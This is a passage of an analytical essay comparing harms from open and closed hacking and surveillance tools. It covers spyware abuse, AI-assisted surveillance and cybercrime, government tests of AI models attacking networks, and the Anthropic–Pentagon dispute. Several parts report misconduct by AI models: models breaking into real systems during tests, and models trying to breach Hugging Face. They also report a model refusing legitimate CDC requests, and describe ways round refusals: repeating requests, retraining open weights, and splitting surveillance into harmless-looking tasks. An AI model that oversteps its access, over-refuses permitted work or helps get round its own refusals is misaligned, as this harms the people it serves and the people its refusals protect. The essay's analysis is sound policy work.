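Open tools give citizens some of the state's power, but this may not reduce domination. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that the people must be able to resist the government to be free from domination by it, but that a people with that much power could also dominate any single person. Publishing Pegasus would illustrate this on a small scale, since citizens could use it to spy on ministers and also on their neighbours and former wives. If Simpson is right, nobody can abolish domination altogether, and the practical question is which arrangement leaves less of it. Answering that requires the same kind of rough estimate as the worked example.

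### Surveillance that prevents violence

Some surveillance protects people from much worse harm by others, which makes it harder to argue that repression is the greater harm. In the example, 7,000 of the 10,000 people targeted each year are not victims of abuse. If one in 500 of those hacks prevented a killing, spyware would save 14 lives a year. Under a ban, those 14 people would die unless police found another way to get the evidence.

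This benefit should count against a ban, but it hardly counts in favour of abuse. A judge can refuse a warrant to hack a reporter without stopping the police from hacking a terrorist. A theory of domination allows for the same distinction. *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* (Beaumont, 2019) discusses legitimate, non-arbitrary coercion of people who would otherwise dominate others. Hacking a kidnapper's phone under a court's supervision fits that description, unlike the unsupervised hacking of Koukakis's phone.

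Mexico's record suggests that a government may be unable to get the benefit of hacking tools without the abuse. If every ten useful hacks came with four abusive ones regardless of the rules, whether the tools were worth using would depend on how many of the useful hacks were necessary. The governments that could publish evidence of that generally choose not to.

### Can many small harms outweigh a few grave ones?

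The calculation so far adds up harms of every size, so enough delayed appointments count as much as one murdered dissident. Many philosophers reject this. T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or they can wait until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that most people share this intuition.

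Zhang (2024) notes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon later called his treatment of adding up harms the least satisfactory part of his book. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a more precise version of Scanlon's approach. On his view, everybody whose health is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. One should then do whatever satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

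Voorhoeve decides which claims count by asking what a person may decently do for herself. Someone about to lose the use of her legs may spend her own money to prevent it, even if the same money would save a stranger's life. So preventing enough cases of paralysis can take priority over saving one life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a mild headache, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% agreed with both judgements. Another 31% would save the life in either case, and 4% thought enough cases of either ailment could outweigh the life. Voorhoeve points out that these respondents do not represent the public and may not represent philosophers either.

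This rule changes the result of the worked example considerably. When lives are at stake, interrupted cancer treatment counts, but a late passport or a week of overtime does not. Suppose one in 100 ransomware victims and one in ten victims of spyware abuse suffer badly enough to count. That leaves 550 attributable victims of ransomware and 90 of spyware abuse, so repression is worse if its serious victims suffer, on average, more than about six times as much as ransomware's. Without the rule, the threshold was 61 times. The fractions are invented, but a larger proportion of crime's victims almost certainly suffer only minor harm, so the rule would favour the view that repression is worse.

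The rule also excludes a harm on which that view relies. Repression overtook crime in the example because of institutional damage worth $10 to each Pole, and a loss of $10 is no worse than a headache. Somebody who ignores ransomware victims who suffer minor harm cannot consistently count 37 million citizens who each lose almost nothing. Institutional damage would still count if it eventually caused grave harms, for example because an unexposed scandal left a hospital unsafe, since each citizen would then face a small *risk* of something terrible.

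Philosophers disagree about how to treat such risks. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, Michael Otsuka would not add up many people's low risks of death to outweigh one person's certain serious harm. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* argues instead that preventing a small risk of serious harm to many people sometimes takes priority over saving a few people who would certainly suffer the same harm.

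Suppose publishing a tool gives each of ten million hospital patients an extra one-in-a-million risk of death, while keeping it closed means that one dissident will certainly be killed. If the patients' risks are independent, about ten will die, and it is almost certain that at least one will. Letting ten people die because nobody yet knows their names seems wrong, especially when governments make such decisions repeatedly. Expected deaths should therefore count nearly as much as certain ones. This strengthens the case against crime, whose future victims are mostly anonymous, and also the case against repression, whose victims include people who will eventually suffer from failures that nobody exposed.

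None of these rules fully settles which pattern is worse. Voorhoeve limits the argument to natural harms and to outcomes known for certain, whereas hackers inflict harm deliberately and nobody knows in advance whom they will hurt. A rule that always protects whoever is worst off would not rank the two patterns either, because the worst-off victims of both died.

### How the ranking depends on the government

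In the worked example, if *r* is 20 and institutions are unharmed, ransomware does about three times as much attributable harm as spyware abuse. Institutional damage worth $10 a head in one country of Poland's size would remove the difference, and governments abuse spyware in many countries. It is therefore more likely than not that closed tools do more attributable harm through repression than open tools do through ransomware, even though ransomware does more harm in total. A fairly large error in the attributable share would not change this judgement. If open tools accounted for 25% of ransomware, the institutional damage needed to match the harm from ransomware would be about $70 a head in one such country, or $10 a head in seven. The judgement would no longer hold if evidence showed that surveillance of critics hardly affects how countries are governed.

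Where independent judges review each warrant and can read the logs, police abuse of hacking tools should be rarer and easier to stop. Mass crime is then probably the worse pattern of harm, and letting only the police have an exploit is better than publishing it.

Spyware's victims suffer most in entrenched dictatorships, where the police can torture them, but it may do little further damage to institutions there because no free press or fair elections are left to undermine. The exception is spying on exiles, who may be the government's only effective critics and whom it has few other ways to reach.

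The institutional damage is probably greatest in countries like Poland in 2019, where the opposition could still win an election and the security services took orders from the politicians who would then lose power.

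## How does AI change each pattern of harm?

Krzysztof Brejza says the people who hacked his phone took 85,000 messages. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would have needed about 236 hours, or six working weeks, to read them once. Governments have long been able to collect much more than their staff can read. AI is removing that limit, which mainly threatens to widen repression. AI can also do much of the work of breaking into computers, which used to take skilled people, and this mainly threatens to increase crime.

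### The labour limit on surveillance

A recorded phone call is of no use to the police until someone listens to it. The need for listeners protects people whom the state could watch but has no particular reason to. Suppose people in a country of ten million make two million hours of phone calls a day. Listening to everything would take about 290,000 officers working seven-hour days, 100,000 more than the number of Stasi informers. If software could transcribe and sort an hour of speech for ten cents, the same job would cost $73 million a year, about the price of eleven of NSO's most expensive one-year licences. These figures are hypothetical, but the price would have to be many times higher to deter a wealthy government.

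AI can also translate conversations in a minority language that few officers speak, and link a face on a street camera to a phone number and a train ticket. Its most important use may be to score everybody by how likely they seem to organise a protest. Officers can then use surveillance of the whole population to choose whom to repress, and no longer have to start with people they already suspect.

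The choice would often be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the ten million people are organising protests, and the software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags about 100,900 people, of whom fewer than one in 100 are organisers. No honest court would accept that as evidence. But the police would have 99% fewer people to investigate, and a government willing to punish innocent people could deny all 100,900 passports or public jobs. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but the organisers would still be targeted.

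A government can only analyse data it has. Phone companies, street cameras and systems like Russia's SORM supply a lot, but not the contents of encrypted messages. To read those, the police still have to hack or seize phones. They also still need people to make arrests.

Fear could affect more people than it does with spyware, because anyone might expect a computer to check their calls. Penney's finding about Wikipedia readers therefore applies better to this kind of surveillance than to Pegasus.

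### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI suppresses unrest is older than current language models. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied police purchases of facial recognition in China. They identified 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in news coverage from 2014 to 2020, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after local unrest rose.

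It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy it where there has been unrest, so areas with more AI could have more unrest even if the AI reduces it. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They predicted each area's unrest from 18 weather measurements combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Then they tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

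In the main estimate, the effect of such weather is 0.92 − 0.23*A*, where *A* is how far an area's stock of police AI is above the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how much areas typically differ). The effect is therefore a quarter smaller in an area one standard deviation above the average than in an average area.

Surveillance cameras did not reduce unrest by themselves, but cameras and facial recognition together cut the effect of weather on unrest by more than half. We would expect this from the labour limit, since extra footage is useless if nobody can watch it. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of recruits desk jobs. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so competent, modern local government probably does not explain the weaker effect of weather on its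 own.

The estimate is imprecise. In its simplest form, it narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level, though it passes when the researchers account for population. The data also come from news reports, so a drop in coverage could be mistaken for a drop in unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors mostly allow reports of local unrest. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. The study also does not count arrests, so it cannot show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because the police had already detained the organisers.

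The purchases affected people outside China too. Companies that won police contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting their products.

### What states have done with language models

Governments can use language models to monitor what people say, much as they use facial recognition to monitor faces. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were writing sales pitches and fixing code for a tool that searched social media for protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to Chinese security services. It appeared to run at least partly on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. In October 2025 OpenAI banned more accounts, which it thought had links to Chinese government bodies. One user had wanted help with a proposal to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records.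 In February 2026 OpenAI described a user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement who had edited reports on a campaign to harass dissidents abroad. The campaign seemed to employ hundreds of people, which suggests that it still relied on human labor.

These cases are better evidence of what officials want than of what they have built, because OpenAI could see people drafting proposals but not whether any police force adopted them. A careful agency would run the analysis on its own computers, where no AI company could watch, so the users OpenAI caught were probably careless.

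Transcribing calls and sorting messages does not require the most capable model, and the Llama case suggests that free models are already good enough for some of this work. A developer that refuses to help with mass surveillance can therefore do little about a government that downloads someone else's model. It has more influence over agencies that want its product, which is partly why Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over domestic surveillance in early 2026.

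AI also lets a state hack with fewer people. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with ordinary open-source hacking tools, though its reports to the hackers sometimes included passwords that did not work.

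### What AI makes cheaper for criminals

Litvak found that attackers seldom adopted public tools that were hard to understand. AI makes this less of an obstacle, because a beginner can ask a model to operate the tool. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who had used Claude to write ransomware, which they sold for $400 to $1,200. They apparently could not have written the difficult parts unaided. Anthropic also described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care, and extort them.

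Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use frameworks that let an AI model carry out an intrusion by itself. Security professionals developed these frameworks to test their own defences, and criminals then adopted them, as they did with Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex, the most prominent of these frameworks. Artex was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

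According to the NCSC, these frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least until someone builds a quieter one.

Making familiar attacks cheaper can still create many new victims. Suppose a small company has a 5% chance of paying a $10,000 ransom, so attacking it is worth $500 on average. If the attack takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the company becomes worth attacking, as do the many other small companies like it.

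It is unclear how much total crime has risen. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were already issuing fixes at record rates because of AI, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's later warning does not contradict this, because criminals may partly be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, part of its annual review for 2026, the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals.

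AI may matter more for fraud, which causes most reported losses, than for hacking. Much of a fraudster's work is talking to victims, and a language model can hold thousands of these conversations in any major language. Fairly old open-weight models can write plausible messages, so restricting the newest ones would do little to reduce fraud.

Like earlier hacking tools, AI helps ransomware gangs much less with getting paid and laundering the money than with carrying out attacks. Cheaper attacks do not make victims richer or more willing to pay, and payment rates were already falling.

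### Hosted and open-weight models in criminal hands

The NCSC mentions cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to hosted models as sources of the AI in these attacks. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, monitor an account or close it. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards against hacking, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would still have at least one success about half the time. But repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the account, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Resellers weaken this protection because they let criminals move to another account when one is closed.

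Open-weight models offer almost no such protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task. Repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal. Even a model that refused more firmly would be a small obstacle, since users can retrain it to comply.

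This difference also distorts the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI can see and report misuse of their own models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the developer of an open model can no longer see what people do with it. Company reports therefore make hosted models look like a larger part of the problem than they are. The NCSC learns about attacks from victims, whichever model the attacker used, and it names open models among the causes.

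### The December 2026 tests

Criminals' current use of AI is a poor guide to what the best models can do. AISI tested several of them on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier simulations, but Zero Energy's designers had reviewed the network's security and planted no route for the models to find.

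Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

Because the safeguards were off, the test measures what someone could do with a stolen or unrestricted copy of the model, not with an ordinary ChatGPT account. The test's lack of defenders probably matters more for predicting harm. If real AI attacks are as noisy as the NCSC finds, an alert company might stop one within five hours, though many victims are no more alert than the Irish health service was.

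Other tests have found limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes challenges to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". But models have got into real systems by accident during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. This suggests that a criminal with a comparable model could do a lot of damage without using its most advanced skills.

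### How soon could criminals run a comparable model?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open models reproduce a closed model's abilities after 6 to 18 months. He welcomes this delay because it allows the most capable models to be monitored while a useful open-source ecosystem thrives. He wrote this in April 2026, just after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone.

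Later tests suggest that the lag in hacking is near or below the bottom of his range. In its first public analysis of the lag, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, open models can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can.

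The table shows results on The Last Ones, an easier simulated network. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The figures come from AISI and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart.

| Model | Date | Weights | Average steps completed | Full successes in 10 attempts |
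|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models | Tested by July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 matched a closed model from five months earlier on the average number of steps. Its single success may matter more to a criminal than its average. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts on similar networks have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. But the test network was weakly defended, and the testers gave the model its first foothold.

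Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. When testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, it turned none of them into an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. The best US models did so for about 20. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not show whether open models will soon repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

If open models lag by 4 to 10 months, counting from the December tests, one would reach Astra's level between April and October 2027. Lambert's range would put this between June 2027 and June 2028. Late 2027 is a reasonable central guess. An open model could take much longer if exploit writing proves hard to reproduce, or if the companies that now publish their best models stop.

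Lambert also thinks the cost of running such a model will keep it from most criminals. By his own rough estimate, a model of Mythos's size, which he assumed to be about 8 trillion parameters, would need about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. The largest open models at the time had about 1 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and TechInformed confirms that its developer has since released the weights. If cost rises in proportion to size, running Kimi K3 would take about 35 chips and $3,500 a day.

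That would deter a teenager but not an established ransomware gang. The median ransom payment in 2025, nearly $60,000, would pay for 17 days. Attackers also do not need their own set of chips. They can rent a model from a hosting company, which spreads the cost of its machines over many customers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. A criminal who rents a model this way gives up some secrecy, but could look for a host that asks few questions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* agrees with Lambert that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, develops the GLM models and has an interest in that conclusion, and AISI's cost estimates are evidence against it.

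### What defenders gain

Software makers have already gained a lot from AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed over a thousand in October 2026. The lag helps them, because those with access to the best closed models can look for flaws before criminals have anything similar.

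A fix protects only the people who install it, and AI should help attackers work backwards from the fix to an exploit more quickly. A phone that updates itself overnight will be safer, but a hospital that takes months to update its servers may be in more danger than before. Updates also don't stop attackers from logging in with stolen passwords, which is how many break-ins happen.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. A hospital whose AI wrongly disconnects a server may have to cancel operations, whereas an attacker whose AI crashes one can try somewhere else. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites early polling in which experts also leaned towards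 a short-term advantage for attackers.

Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, The Decoder reports. Defenders can use an open model to examine sensitive records without sending them to another company, and the model's developer cannot withdraw it during an attack.

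Finding and fixing flaws faster could eventually make targeted repression more expensive as well. If Apple and Google use AI to remove flaws before spyware companies find them, a zero-click infection will cost more and stop working sooner. Spyware companies can use AI to search for the same flaws, so the result depends on which side searches harder and has better models. Faster fixes would not help people whose government watches them through phone companies and street cameras, because this surveillance does not need a flaw in anyone's phone.

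## Can the few who hold a closed capability prevent its abuse?

A government that records its citizens' calls and movements needs software to sort the recordings, and the companies with the best AI models could refuse to provide it. A spyware vendor could also refuse to serve a ministry that hacks reporters. Publishers of open tools can no longer refuse anyone after release. To prevent abuse, the holder of a closed tool must be able to see how customers use it, refuse particular uses, cut a customer off, and withstand pressure from a state that wants the tool anyway.

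A weakness in any of these powers makes the others less effective. Suppose a vendor learns of half the serious abuses of its product, can disconnect the customer in 80% of those cases, and is willing to lose the customer's business in half of the cases where it can disconnect them. It will act on 20% of serious abuses, and only after someone has been hacked.

### Paragon and Italy

Paragon sold its Graphite spyware to Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services. After Italy was accused in 2025 of misusing Graphite, Paragon cancelled both contracts instead of investigating, according to a WIRED report recounted in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026). Paragon reportedly has "no technical way to know if customers misuse its software" and no way to disable it for those who do.

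Paragon also says that Graphite stops working after about 12 hours without essential updates. If so, Paragon can disable a customer's spyware by withholding updates, though an operator could copy data from a lot of phones in 12 hours. Sandvik is sceptical, because Citizen Lab found that Russia had used a Cellebrite tool on an activist's phone after Cellebrite cancelled the contract. But withholding updates should work better against Graphite's customers than it did against Cellebrite's, because zero-click spyware needs a flaw that Apple or Google has not yet fixed, while an old extraction tool can still open an old phone that police are holding.

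Vendors partly choose not to see how customers use their tools. NSO has disconnected customers, and Polish investigators concluded that the company could technically reach the data Pegasus collected. A vendor can have good reasons to avoid such access, which exposes victims' messages to one more company and police investigations to a foreign one. But avoiding it also suits a vendor that would rather not know about abuse. As a compromise, the software could log every target's phone number in a form the operator cannot alter, and an independent inspector in the customer's country could read the log. The inspector could then notice a newspaper editor's number without the vendor seeing the editor's messages.

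Copasir, the Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, reviewed some of the surveillance and found that the services had acted lawfully in targeting three activists, Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio. Rijtano reports that the activists dispute the justifications and say the surveillance seriously violated their rights. Both positions can be true if Italian law permits more than it should. The finding also does not explain who hacked the editor Francesco Cancellato.

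Paragon thus dropped a customer whose surveillance of these three people was legal, according to a parliamentary committee. A vendor can evidently apply a stricter standard than the law does. But because Paragon did not investigate, the victims learned nothing from its decision, and Paragon had no better idea of which other customers to worry about.

Paragon could also afford to lose Italy as a customer. Paragon and REDLattice, the American company it has merged with, earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29% (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). The combined company plans to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange, which will make its business somewhat more transparent. Investors may press it to avoid scandals, and Access Now has already written to four pension funds that have invested in the company's owner (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026, *Beware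 of spyware*). But financial accounts don't show whose phones the customers hacked, and investors also want the company to grow.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The national security version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Agencies could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists most of it as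 undisputed.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract to buy AI.

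Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* points out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is essential.

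Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. A formal letter followed on 4 March. Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, had signed a memo on 2 March calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

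### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. The law at issue in that case concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. The government had first suggested that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, then conceded that the company could not do this. In a memo, the government cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk rating. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and no one in government had recorded a supply-chain concern during that time.

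Lin left the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier. But she prohibited punishing the company in ways that went far beyond switching suppliers, such as forbidding an arms manufacturer to use Claude in its civilian business.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result under the other law, a 2018 act on supply-chain security. It upheld the label by two votes to one, so the military and its contractors still cannot use Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions. It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

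The two courts disagree about the motive as well as the law. Lin's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because a department that simply could not accept a supplier's terms would not have needed to stop other companies from dealing with it. The appeals court's view is stronger on the narrower point that a customer may reasonably avoid software that sometimes declines to work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had also stressed at a hearing in May that AI is unpredictable. That is true, but it is equally true of the models the Pentagon buys from Anthropic's competitors.

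Neither ruling is likely to be final. The government appealed an earlier, temporary order by Lin, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government was expected to fight the August decision too. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists that case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

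### What Anthropic could see and stop

The California case also produced an unusually detailed account of what an AI company can do once a government has its model. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, and its ban on mass surveillance is only a contractual promise.

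| Power | Paragon | Anthropic, ordinary customers | Anthropic, Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | Reportedly none | Automatic detection of harmful activity | None |
| Refusing a use | No reported way to block one target | Contract terms, trained refusals and some blocking in real time | Contract terms and trained refusals |
| Cutting off | Stops updates; the spyware reportedly fails in about 12 hours | Closes the account | Can only withhold the next model |
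| Withstanding pressure | Dropped Italy, but depends on governments for its sales | Has many other customers | Refused, then won one case and lost another |

Anthropic therefore has the least control over the customer with the most power to repress people. This is understandable, since no military wants a private company reading its secret plans. But it means that a closed AI model used by a security service is supervised about as poorly as Graphite. Cutting off a customer may even be less effective for Anthropic than for Graphite's maker, because Apple's next update can make an exploit useless, whereas a model that can sort phone calls today will still be able to sort them in five years.

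Trained refusals are the only safeguard that stays with a model when it is deployed on a secret network. They work without anyone monitoring how the model is used, and spyware has no equivalent. But a model can only refuse requests it recognises as harmful. An agency could ask one copy of Claude to transcribe calls, another to translate them and a third to match names with train tickets, and none of these requests would look like mass surveillance on its own.

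Making the model refuse more readily would block more legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A disease laboratory and someone planning a biological attack may ask similar questions, and an intelligence agency's lawful and unlawful requests are probably even harder to tell apart.

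### Should elected officials decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president, but they never chose Amodei and can't dismiss him. The appeals court's majority agreed that weighing the risks of new technology is a job for the president and the defence secretary. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, also argues that Anthropic's prohibitions are vague. Its article *In Claude We Trust?* says this vagueness could give a private company authority over an agency responsible for national security. It is unclear, for example, how many people an agency must watch before the surveillance is "mass".

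The argument is most persuasive about decisions made during a war. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered, at a meeting in December 2025, to consider exceptions to its limits if officials phoned for permission. A commander should not have to wait for a software company's permission. Anthropic says it has never believed that a private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two limits concern broad areas of use. If it means this, a fixed prohibition the Pentagon knows about in advance is better than exceptions granted by phone.

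The disagreement over whether a company may refuse to supply the Pentagon is smaller than the public quarrel suggests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Thayer objects to a company supplying critical software while reserving control over lawful military uses. That is a fair reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not justify cutting Anthropic off from unrelated customers.

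Winning an election does less to justify a government's domestic surveillance than its military decisions, because surveillance can interfere with elections, as it did in Poland in 2019. The UnPopulist argues that Anthropic is doing Congress's job, which seems right, but this is more a criticism of Congress than a reason to rely on Anthropic. A company is a poor substitute for a legislature. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and a new chief executive could give up the remaining two.

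### What resistance costs

Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it because they were worried about the measures. It could still afford to refuse because most of its business does not depend on the Pentagon. A spyware vendor that sells only to governments does not have this other revenue.

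Anthropic also had a model, Mythos, that the government still wanted. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the supply-chain label in court, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. News reports cited in the case said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A company with an inferior model would have been easier to punish, as would one in a country without independent courts, where it could hardly have sued the defence ministry.

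Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that, after this dispute, contractors may become more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. That would be a serious loss, because the public learned what the Pentagon was asking for through one supplier's open objection. If suppliers object privately or not at all, voters and Congress have nothing to react to.

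A refusal also achieves little if a competitor says yes. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's national security lead said the company understood "all lawful use" to mean the law as it stood when the contract was signed. *Department of War*, a post from the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that contracts do not usually work that way and that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules itself. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". Amodei runs a rival company and was angry, so his opinion should carry little weight, but any such clause is weaker if one party can rewrite the rules.

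Suppose four companies have a capable enough model, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing to help with a government's abusive programme. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the government will probably find a willing supplier. After watching what happened to Anthropic, each company may be less likely to refuse. If each company's chance of refusing falls to 50%, the chance that all four refuse is about 6%.

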